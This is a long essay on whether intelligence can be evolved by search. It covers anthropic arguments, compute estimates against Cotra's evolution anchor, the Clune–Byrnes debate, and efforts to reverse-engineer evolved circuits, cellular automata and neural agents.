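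Some recent discoveries don't seem to rely on an evolutionary loop. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (November 2026), Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush describe improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. They credit teams of AI agents and formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof. Agents can still try variations and keep the best, so the difference from evolution may be one of degree, but an agent that can reason about why an algorithm is correct has more than a score to guide it.

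### Where the understanding went

A person who uses AlphaEvolve can know less than Koza or Hillis did, because she doesn't have to invent rules for changing programs. Novikov and colleagues point out that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of the problem. The user still needs a good way to score programs, but she may not understand the edits that raise the score.

A search that uses a language model to generate variation still depends on human understanding, because the model supplies knowledge that programmers and mathematicians worked out and wrote down. Turing expected his experimenter to beat natural evolution by tracing the cause of a weakness and thinking of a change to fix it. Language models now do some of that work.

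Hillis's copied exchanges and Koza's functions are easy to list, but nobody can list what a language model contributes. Its knowledge is spread across billions of parameters adjusted by gradient descent, and people understand only a little of how they work together. The loop still fits in a few lines of code, but the line that makes varied copies now calls a language model, which is far more complicated than most of the programs the loop produces.

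The method works so well because the language model that supplies the variation is already fairly intelligent, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to evolve intelligence without understanding it. The method can still find things that nobody knew, such as the matrix multiplication algorithm that uses 48 multiplications and the new Ramsey bounds, but a computer could check those answers exactly. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to evolving a general ability, but it didn't change the language model that supplied most of that ability.

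## What natural evolution proves, and what repeating it would cost

Natural evolution produced people from molecules that copied themselves imperfectly. It took about four billion years and had no language model to suggest variations. This is the best reason to expect that a search with no intelligence in it can produce intelligence. The evidence is weaker if evolution was very lucky, and people can use this approach only if repeating evolution would take a feasible amount of computation.

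### The argument and its premises

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared thinking machines to flying machines. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought animals had done the same for intelligence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence without any miracle, and if evolution could do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

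Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, split this into two arguments. One is about evolutionary search itself:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not very hard for evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat evolution's search within a human timescale.
4. Therefore evolutionary search on computers will produce human-level intelligence before long.

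The other argument keeps the first two premises but makes no assumption about fast computers, so it needs no estimate of computing power. On this argument, if a blind process produced intelligence without great difficulty, engineers shouldn't find it extremely difficult either, whatever method they use. This requires confidence that engineers are good at finding what evolution found. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need to mention evolution.

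Both arguments need premise 2, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with two scenarios. In the easy one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent life. In the hard one, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligent life.

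### Every observer comes from a success

In both scenarios, every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors, because a planet where evolution failed to produce intelligent life would have no one on it to observe the failure. Evolution's success on Earth therefore doesn't show that the hard scenario is improbable, just as a survey of lottery winners doesn't show the odds of winning.

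Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading approaches with an example. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms and must judge how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. If the coin landed heads, everyone sees a number from 1 to 10, and if it landed tails, only 1% of people do, so seeing such a number raises the probability of heads to 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Tails was therefore 100 times as likely as heads before you saw the number, and seeing a low number makes them equally likely.

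The easy scenario contains 10^1000 times as many civilisations like ours, so under the self-indication assumption our existence favours it by that factor. Even evidence a trillion trillion times more probable under the hard scenario would barely weaken that conclusion. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of a world with infinitely many observers like herself must become certain that she lives in one. Shulman and Bostrom concede that drawing such strong conclusions from almost no evidence may seem objectionable.

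Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence for or against premise 2. But we can still learn from features of our planet that a civilisation could exist without. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, and we think both equally likely. We could have existed without bats, so finding them here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

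### Octopuses and crows

Intelligent animals outside the human line are evidence of this kind. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to apes in intelligence.

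Evolution went from a simple nervous system to memory, learning and tool use several times. If any of those steps had needed extraordinary luck, we would expect it to have happened only among our own ancestors.

This evidence doesn't rule out luck. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and such nervous systems may have needed enormous luck to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some obscure advantage that made intelligence easier to evolve later. Every animal with eyes, for example, uses the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes, all of which the common ancestor already had, even though eyes look like a textbook case of repeated invention. Luck in the planet's history, such as the timing of an asteroid impact, could also have helped many lineages at once.

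Human-level intelligence appeared only once. The last step might be very hard, or the first species to take it might stop others from following, as people have done by occupying the niche and driving their closest relatives extinct. A crow's brain may also work on principles that, like those of a chess program, don't extend to human-level intelligence. Slides by Shulman list three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, it is a hard step up from crows and octopuses, or the shared ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible brain design, a piece of luck that all observers will find in their past.

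### Locks, and a billion years to spare

The dates of evolution's steps provide more evidence. The economist Robin Hanson imagined someone facing five locks that take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open by random guessing. She has one hour for all five, and we hear about her only if she succeeds. In the rare successes, the two easy locks take roughly their usual time, but the three hard ones each take around 0.2 or 0.3 hours. A lock that normally took a million years would also take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in those cases.

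So the dates can't show how hard any step was, but they limit how many hard steps there were. In a successful run, the time left over is also typically about as long as the gap between two hard locks. With a hundred hard locks, about four in five successes would come in the last minute.

The Earth became habitable about 5.5 billion years before it will stop being so, and 1.1 billion of those years remain. The chance of completing n hard steps in a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Among planets that succeed before their time runs out, the share that succeed as early as ours is therefore

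```
(4.4 / 5.5)^n  =  0.8^n
```

This probability is 51% with 3 hard steps, 21% with 7 (the figure Hanson obtained), about 1% with 20, and one in five billion with 100. A long series of lucky accidents is therefore very unlikely. By the same reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom are confident that our ancestors have taken no more than one hard step since they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees 6 million years ago.

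However, one hard step is enough to make intelligence arbitrarily rare, because the model puts no limit on how hard a single step can be. The physicist Brandon Carter thought the timing of our evolution suggested that intelligence is rare. He reasoned that nothing in biology ties the typical time for intelligence to evolve to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early in the Earth's history. We appeared late, so it is probably much longer, and intelligence does not have time to evolve on most planets.

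The model also assumes that each hard step has a constant chance of happening and that no early step rules out later ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that it would not account for a trap in which a poor design for a nervous system usually appears first and takes over the niche before a better one can evolve.

How much evolution's luck matters to someone building AI depends on where the hard steps were. Luck in the origin of life or of complex cells doesn't matter, because an engineer starts with a working computer. There is good evidence that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to get from early nervous systems to the intelligence of crows and octopuses. The evidence is much weaker for the step from that level to human intelligence, and there is almost none for the first neurons. It therefore supports premise 2 only in this limited form.

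### Counting evolution's neurons

Premise 3 is a matter of arithmetic. Shulman and Bostrom assume that an engineer can skip everything before the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. They then ask what it would take to simulate every neuron that has lived since, because testing a candidate brain means running it.

There are about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they would have 10^24 neurons in all. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Before farming, all humans together had fewer than 10^18 neurons, less than one ten-millionth of that total.

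To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. The number of operations per second it needs is therefore 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34, multiplied by the cost of simulating one neuron for one second. An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. The cost depends on the level of detail:

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second for a one-year run |
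|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1,200,000 | about 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The high end matches their own factors, but the low end is a thousand times lower than those factors imply. They say abstract models save two or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) compared with the simple neuron, which brings 10^37 down to 10^34 at the lowest. They may have subtracted the three orders twice, which would give 10^31, but they don't show the calculation.

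The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, it would have taken about 100 years before a single machine could perform 10^31 operations per second, and about 120 years to reach the corrected figure of 10^34.

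### What an engineer could leave out

These numbers are for copying evolution with all its waste, and as a search for intelligence, natural selection was very wasteful. Much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It often selected against intelligence, because a large brain uses energy and delays maturity, and in a dangerous place an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. Evolution also got stuck on local peaks that a person might notice and avoid, for example by setting a series of gradually harder tests.

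An engineer could also give each brain a short test instead of simulating its whole life, and this might work as well for selection. Most of the computation in the estimate is used to simulate animals as they feed, sleep and flee, yet each life provides at most a few bits of information for selection.

Shulman and Bostrom think such savings would remove many orders of magnitude, but they write that "for aught we know" it could be 5, 10 or 25. The largest training runs of 2026 used about 10^27 operations in total. The lowest version of the estimate, a year at 10^34 operations per second, comes to about 3 × 10^41. Savings of 10 orders of magnitude would still leave it at about 30,000 times the size of those runs. Savings of 25 orders would put even the highest version within reach.

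### The cost of a world

The neuron count leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which natural evolution didn't need because the physical world already existed. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the smallest particle, the project would be hopeless. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but they move in real time, so repeating the important stages could take millions of years.

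Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the world needs to be so realistic. They think a set of artificial problems, designed to reward abstract reasoning rather than fast reflexes, would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but it moves part of the difficulty from computing to designing the problems. POET shows how far people have got with generating problems automatically, and its obstacle courses of gaps and stumps don't reward much abstract reasoning.

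Published guesses barely narrow down how much computation it would take to simulate the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Nuño Sempere's estimate runs from 5 × 10^27 operations to at least 4 × 10^29, which is negligible compared with the computation needed for the neurons. Jennifer Lin thinks the environment could account for a significant fraction of the total. Simulating every molecule on Earth would take about 10^60 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up after about 15 hours.

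### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who wanted to forecast when people would be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, explains that the framework treats computing power as the main bottleneck to progress. Cotra compared the computation required with six biological quantities, and one of them, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that nervous systems have ever done:

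```
10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations
```

The average animal in this sum is about as complex as a nematode worm. Cotra's figure is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom's is a rate for a run lasting one year, so the two look further apart than they are. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so their range, with the low end corrected, comes to a total of 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51. Cotra's total would match the low end if she hadn't rounded a billion years down to 10^16 seconds.

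The two estimates match partly by luck. Both come to 10^25 operations per second of evolutionary time, but Cotra assumed more animals and far smaller brains. If she had used electrically realistic neurons, her total would have been tens of thousands of times higher.

Cotra treated the anchor as a soft upper limit, reasoning that human designs and training methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, and gave it only 10% weight in her forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil would add up to six orders of magnitude to the compute estimate to account for the selection effect. If the Earth was lucky, a repeat would have to simulate many planets to be confident of one success. Marius Hobbhahn would cut the weight to 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient and engineers have better methods.

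### How far away that is in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took nearly 10^27 operations to train, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 in 2023. These are outside estimates, because the companies don't publish the details. Cotra's anchor is about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) times larger than Astra's training run.

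Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the training run used 100,000 graphics chips for 90 to 120 days, at an operating cost of $500 million to $1 billion. At that price per operation, 10^41 operations would cost several hundred million times what the world produces in a year.

As prices have fallen and budgets have grown, the computation used to train the leading language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. If that continued, training runs would reach 10^41 operations in about 20 years. Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was closer to threefold a year, and at that rate it would take about 30 years.

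Neither rate can continue for that long with chips similar to today's. Internazionale reports that the energy needed to train the largest models doubles every year. At that rate, it would grow about a million-fold in twenty years. Under Infobae's assumptions about power, training Astra consumed roughly 0.7 terawatt-hours of electricity. A million times that is more than 20 times the electricity the world now generates in a year.

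All the AI chips in the world wouldn't be enough either. In January 2026 they had the computing capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so together they could perform about 1.5 × 10^22. The least demanding version of Shulman and Bostrom's one-year run needs 700 billion times that rate. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that this capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, much faster than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. But much of that growth comes from buying more chips, which has to slow down eventually.

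So premise 3 is false for a direct repeat of evolution, and nobody knows whether it is true for a more efficient version. People who still hope to evolve intelligence need to explain which parts of evolution they could reproduce with less computation.

### Clune's bet on searching for everything

Jeff Clune, who helped develop MAP-Elites and POET, argues for trying in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), which contrasts two routes to general AI. On the manual route, researchers discover the necessary building blocks one by one and then work out how to combine them. Clune lists nearly 60 candidates, such as memory, attention and planning, and asks how many are still missing. Even if each block could only be included or left out, 60 blocks would allow about 10^18 combinations, and blocks that work well together in one machine may interfere with each other in another.

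Clune's alternative is an "AI-generating algorithm", a search that starts simple and finds the whole design. It would search for the network's architecture, its learning rules, and the environments it learns in together. He considers the environments the hardest and least studied part.

Clune gives two main reasons to expect success. The first is that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones in machine learning. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 let the algorithm learn the features too. Clune expects the same to happen to learning algorithms themselves. The second reason is that evolution has already produced intelligence, which he argues makes searching for everything the only approach we are certain can work.

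"Certain" is too strong, because natural evolution worked once, and we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where it had. It also took an amount of computation that Clune calls unfathomable. He answers that researchers should look for a less computationally demanding abstraction of whatever made natural evolution succeed. But if the abstraction leaves out something essential, the existence proof no longer applies to it.

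Clune thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to succeed first, though he was highly uncertain. He also thought it would probably produce a machine whose inner workings nobody understood. He wanted research on the manual approach to continue even if his succeeded first, partly because people understand things by building them.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves. An outer search may adjust its settings, such as the number of layers or the size of each learning step, but the algorithm would still be designed by people and readable to them. In his preferred comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the human genome, and training corresponds to a child's learning.

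He argues from history that inventors who copied nature never copied its method. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not use evolution to design their aircraft. Likewise, people invented every well-known learning algorithm rather than finding it through an automated search. AutoML-Zero had by then rediscovered several of these algorithms, but this supports his argument as much as it counts against it, since people had invented them first.

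He also explains why search should work for some programs and not for others. It suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand. A program that recognises trucks in photographs, for example, can run thousands of times a second and must somehow contain the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm may take weeks on a supercomputer to run once, so testing millions of them is infeasible, but its principles are simple enough for a person to think of. One such principle is that "things near each other in space and time tend to be related".

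This is the better argument, and the slow, compute-intensive tests in Chen and colleagues' search for a training rule are consistent with it. But the principles look simple partly because people have already found them. If general intelligence needs a complicated learning algorithm, as Clune's long list suggests it might, the argument gives no reason to think that people could write it.

### How people built the strong systems of 2026

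OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pre-training uses gradient descent to teach the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human writing, and reinforcement learning follows. As far as anyone outside the company can tell, the process doesn't involve a population of models competing over generations. OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of adapting to unfamiliar tasks. Some people in the industry, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, say that general AI has arrived.

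Byrnes was right about who writes the learning algorithm. People chose the network design, the training objective and the rule for adjusting the parameters. Automated searches have contributed changes such as Lion and AlphaEvolve's faster calculation for Gemini, but these improved a method that already existed. AI systems are beginning to do some of this work. According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*, which follows a report by Axios, Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant part in overseeing its training. That brings Clune's automated route closer, but through systems that learned from people rather than a search that started from nothing.

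Another of Byrnes's views has held up less well. His essay argued against a broader analogy, in which an outer algorithm, possibly gradient descent, does the real design work and produces an inner system that is intelligent by itself, without people understanding how it works. He thought GPT-3 showed how much a human-written learning algorithm could achieve, but he doubted that such a model could be enough for general AI. He expected a general AI to keep changing its parameters while it thought, as a brain does. The strong models of 2026 mostly reason with fixed parameters and keep track of a problem by writing down intermediate steps. Their abilities came from training, and nobody designed the internal procedures that carry them out.

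Clune's trend has therefore held in one respect. He listed planning and the use of memory among the parts that researchers might have to build separately, but a large model acquires a good deal of both from training. He expected search to take over the architecture and the learning rule next, but that has hardly begun.

### Grown, with the designers' hands on the controls

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay accompanying Astra's release that "AI is grown, more than designed" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*). According to the summary in RBC-Ukraine's *Ми створили інопланетний розум*, his reason is that billions of optimisation steps produce an inner logic too complex for anyone to understand fully.

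The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (Huxiu, 2026) objects that "grown" is a way of shifting responsibility. People choose the data, the error to reduce and how to reduce it, and they can switch the training off. It adds that people may still be able to control a system that nobody can interpret. The commentary argues against calls to slow AI development, but its description of training is accurate, and it doesn't contradict Pachocki, who is talking about the trained model. Engineers can decide everything about how a model trains and still be unable to say how it proves a theorem.

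The hope that Hillis called seductive has therefore largely come true. People have built very capable systems without first understanding intelligence, using about a hundred-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor. But their search method gets far more information from each test than selection does, and they trained the systems on human writing. That writing records much of what human intelligence has worked out, so the training began with the results of the process that an evolutionary search would have to repeat.

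So the success of these models doesn't confirm premise 2. Intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve but fairly easy to learn from beings who already have it.

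## What people found when they took evolved systems apart

Evolutionary search in the 1990s produced systems much smaller than today's large trained models, including a circuit of 100 cells, a table of 128 bits and a network of 14 neurons. Nobody can yet explain how a large trained model proves a theorem, but a few researchers spent years taking such smaller systems apart. Their results are good evidence on whether people can evolve a system first and understand it afterwards.

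In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg describes imaginary machines, such as a cart with two light sensors that each drive the wheel on the opposite side. When a lamp is on the cart's left, the left sensor speeds up the right wheel. The cart turns towards the lamp, goes faster as the light gets brighter, and crashes into it. Someone who saw only this behaviour might suspect a complicated mechanism. Braitenberg called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". A programmer who simulated the carts explains on the page *Braitenberg Vehicles* that guessing a machine's structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves that way. The carts were thought experiments, but Shalizi notes in a review of the book that people had built very similar devices by the 1950s.

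### A circuit that told two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes a search for a circuit that distinguishes a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock to time the incoming wave, which would have made the task easy. It had only a 10-by-10-cell corner of a reprogrammable chip, where each cell performs a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours in less than 5 nanoseconds. Even the faster tone takes about 20,000 times as long to repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

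A string of 1,800 bits specified what every cell did and which signals it received. The computer loaded each of 50 candidates onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. Earlier experiments had failed with a score that checked only whether the output was above the threshold for a logical 1, which gave no credit for small improvements.

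After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The search ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks while Thompson worked on something else.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program freeze cells at a constant 0 or 1. The program left each cell frozen if the circuit's score didn't fall. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of those had no wired path to the output. One of them sent the result of its operation nowhere, yet the circuit performed much worse when it was frozen. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

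The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but began to falter when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the same design onto a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also did worse on another chip of the same model.

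Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later tried to explain how the circuit worked. They measured its power consumption, tapped its internal signals, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips and examined one of its ancestors. They found that the circuit measures the length of single pulses, which last 500 microseconds in the low tone and 50 in the high one.

The circuit has three parts, A, B and C. When a pulse begins, A and B settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds, and nothing more seems to happen until the pulse ends. A then starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted. B and C convert the beginning of that oscillation into a steady output, which is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

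Something in the chip must therefore record the length of the pulse while the whole circuit is idle, but Thompson and Layzell never found out what. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit worked, so the effect seems to be specific to that type of chip. They ruled out heat from the circuit and undetected signals running round its loops. Their best guess was that some tiny, unintended capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They did explain why the unconnected cells mattered. These cells lie on or next to the routes from A to B and C, where signal timing is critical, and freezing the cells had much the same effect as changing the delays in a simulation.

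### Rules that became readable as particles

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once by the same rule. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das (1998) evolved rules for a ring of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depended on its own value and those of the three cells on each side, so a rule was a table giving the next value for each of the 128 possible patterns of seven bits. The task was to set every cell, within 298 steps, to whichever value most cells held at the start.

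A program with access to the whole ring can count the 1s, but here each cell responds to only seven values. The obvious rule, in which every cell adopts the majority value among those seven, scored zero because it produces solid blocks of 0s and 1s that then never change.

The researchers ran the search 300 times, with 100 candidates for 100 generations each. The success rates below are for two examples of each kind of rule that evolved:

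| What the rule does | Runs | Correct with 149 cells | Correct with 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always gives the same answer | 11 | 50% | 50% |
| Gives one answer unless it finds a long block of the other value, then spreads that block | 280 | 64% to 66% | 50% |
| Compares the sizes of regions | 9 | 77% to 78% | 64% to 73% |

These tests used random starts, which are the hardest because 0s and 1s are almost equally common in them. No rule of this type can be right every time on rings of every size, and the best one known in 1998 scored about 86% on a ring of 149 cells.

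One of the rules that compare sizes looks like this in hexadecimal, a compact way of writing bits:

```
0504058605000F77 037755877BFFB77F
```

The table specifies the rule completely but doesn't show how it works. Crutchfield and colleagues compare reading such a table to explaining how a calculator finds square roots from the motion of its electrons. Instead, they printed successive states of the ring one below another, with 1s in black and 0s in white. Most of the picture consisted of three textures: solid white, solid black and checkerboard. They filtered these out, leaving only the boundaries between them. The boundaries moved at constant speeds and changed when they collided, so the researchers called them particles and listed each kind with its speed and the results of its collisions.

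The list shows how the rule compares sizes. A boundary with black on its left and white on its right stays still, while the reverse kind splits into two particles that move apart at one cell per step, with checkerboard growing between them. One particle crosses the white region and the other the black, so the first to reach a stationary boundary has crossed the smaller region. That collision creates a new particle, which moves at three cells per step, catches the other particle and removes the checkerboard.

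Suppose the ring has settled into a block of 85 black cells and a block of 64 white ones. The particle crossing the white block arrives after 64 steps. Its arrival creates a fast particle, which starts 128 cells behind the remaining one and gains two cells per step, so it catches up 64 steps later. The ring is then entirely black, which is the right answer.

Another evolved rule works similarly, with stripes instead of a checkerboard, but its particles approach the boundary at different speeds. When a starting pattern settled into blocks of the same two sizes, the particle crossing the 85 black cells arrived first, and the ring turned white. The difference in speed explains why the striped rule makes more mistakes, and it would be very hard to see by comparing the two rules' tables.

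Crutchfield and colleagues also tested their explanation. They built models that contained only particles, speeds and collisions, and used them to predict the success rates of the checkerboard rule and five of its ancestors. The prediction for the checkerboard rule was 77.5%, the same as the measured rate. The least accurate prediction was 74.7%, for an ancestor that scored 69.1%. This is strong evidence that the particles carry out the computation. But the models took the initial mix of particles from measurements, so they don't explain how a random start turns into particles, and some of the rule's mistakes happen at that stage.

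### An agent that caught circles

A network that controls a body is harder to explain because its actions affect what it senses next. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer (2003) studied a simulated agent that moved left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It had seven distance sensors and 14 neurons, and evolution set the neurons' connections and response times. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used for selection and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones.

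Beer first studied the agent's behaviour, as a psychologist might study an animal's. The agent centred each object, scanned back and forth across it, and then either settled beneath it or moved away. Tests with other shapes showed that it responded mainly to width. It caught most objects narrower than about 33 units, which included the circles, at 30 units wide, but not the diamonds, at about 42. Beer also replaced circles with diamonds in mid-fall. As he made the swap later, the agent's response switched several times between catching and avoiding the object, so he could not identify a single moment of decision.

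He then used dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. For each possible position of an object, he calculated how the agent would eventually move if the object stayed there. The resulting map has zones where the agent centres the object, zones where it moves away, and a central zone where it stops. The neurons take time to respond, so the agent overshoots and swings back, which produces the scanning. The agent usually has little momentum left when a circle enters the central zone, and it catches the circle. With a wider object, the zones where the agent moves away are larger and usually take effect first.

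Beer used this account to make two predictions. The agent wrongly caught some diamonds about 40 units wide because it got stuck in the central zone one swing earlier than it did with circles. He predicted that even wider diamonds would make it get stuck on still earlier swings, so that it would catch them too. It did, at widths of about 48 to 54 units and again from about 59. His second prediction was that briefly cutting one connection between two neurons during the last scan would make the agent avoid circles, and it did.

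Beer found no neuron or group of neurons that stood for "circle", "corner" or "width". The neurons between the sensors and the motors were active at several moments whether the falling object was a circle or a diamond. In his view, the distinction between the two shapes appears only when the network, the body and the object interact.

Some evolved networks have parts that are easier to label. *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) describes an agent that Williams and Beer analysed in 2010. The agent had to respond to a second object according to how it compared with the first. One neuron's state reflected the size of the first object, and switching a different neuron on or off determined whether the agent caught the second.

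It is unclear how far such analysis can go. In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer evolved networks for a task that requires selective attention, and argued that researchers must understand the trade-offs in the task before they can analyse the dynamics in detail. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark admired Beer's analysis but doubted that it would extend to richer minds. A child playing the same game might make a wrong move and know at once that it was wrong. Clark suspected that explaining this would require saying what some of her inner states represent, and that a method which treats neurons, body and surroundings alike could miss those representations.

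### Koza's tangled formula

Evolved programs can be obscure even when every symbol in them is familiar. Koza (1992), in *A Genetic Approach to the Truck Backer Upper Problem*, also took up the problem of the two intertwined spirals. *Out of Control* prints the winning formula, which fills a dense paragraph. These are three of its fragments:

| Fragment | What it does |
|---|---|
| `(% Y Y)` | Divides y by itself, which always gives 1 |
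| `(IFLTE (+ Y Y) (+ X Y) ...)` | Asks whether 2y is at most x + y, which is the same as asking whether y is at most x |
| `(+ -0.12499994 -0.15999997)` | Adds two constants to get about −0.285, a sum that appears five times in the formula |

A long stretch of the formula also appears twice with small changes, probably because recombination copied a branch into a program that already contained a version of it. Koza went back through the formula's ancestors and eventually worked out how it solves the problem.

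According to *Out of Control*, almost any algebra student could describe the spirals in one line. That is fair if the student can use the distance from the centre and the angle around it. None of the operations in the evolved formula gives either of these directly, so some of the formula's messiness comes from the building blocks Koza supplied.

### Why evolved designs are hard to read

The fitness score measures only what a candidate does. A program that divides y by itself scores the same as one that contains the number 1, so selection doesn't favour removing the division. There are usually far more tangled ways than tidy ways to produce a given behaviour, so a search that favours neither will probably find a tangled one.

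Thompson explains why human designs differ from evolved ones. Nobody can solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit while designing it. Engineers therefore divide the circuit into parts they can understand, limit how the parts affect one another, and combine them into larger parts in the same way. This also makes the finished circuit easier to understand. Evolutionary search tests the whole circuit at once, so it doesn't need these restrictions.

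One part of an evolved system can do several jobs, as did the neurons in Beer's agent and the instructions in Lenski's digital organisms that served both simple and complex functions. A part's job can also change during the search. The checkerboard pattern appeared in an ancestor of the best cellular automaton at generation 8, but it had no function yet, since suppressing it made no difference to the score. By generation 17, suppressing it cut the success rate from 59.5% to 54%.

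Evolution on real hardware can also exploit any physical effect that raises the score, even one that a circuit diagram doesn't show. This is probably why Thompson and Layzell got stuck and the others did not. The cellular automata and Beer's agent existed only in software, so the researchers had every equation that governed them and only had to work out the consequences. Thompson had a complete list of the circuit's connections, but the effect that did the timing wasn't on it.

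### Was Braitenberg right?

In all three cases, analyzing the system seems to have taken more effort than evolving it, which fits Braitenberg's law. Thompson's search ran unattended for a few weeks, but a long investigation still left the circuit partly unexplained. Each search for a cellular automaton lasted only 100 generations, but explaining the best automata required a theory of patterns that Crutchfield and others had developed for other purposes. Beer first reported his agent in 1996 and published the full analysis in 2003.

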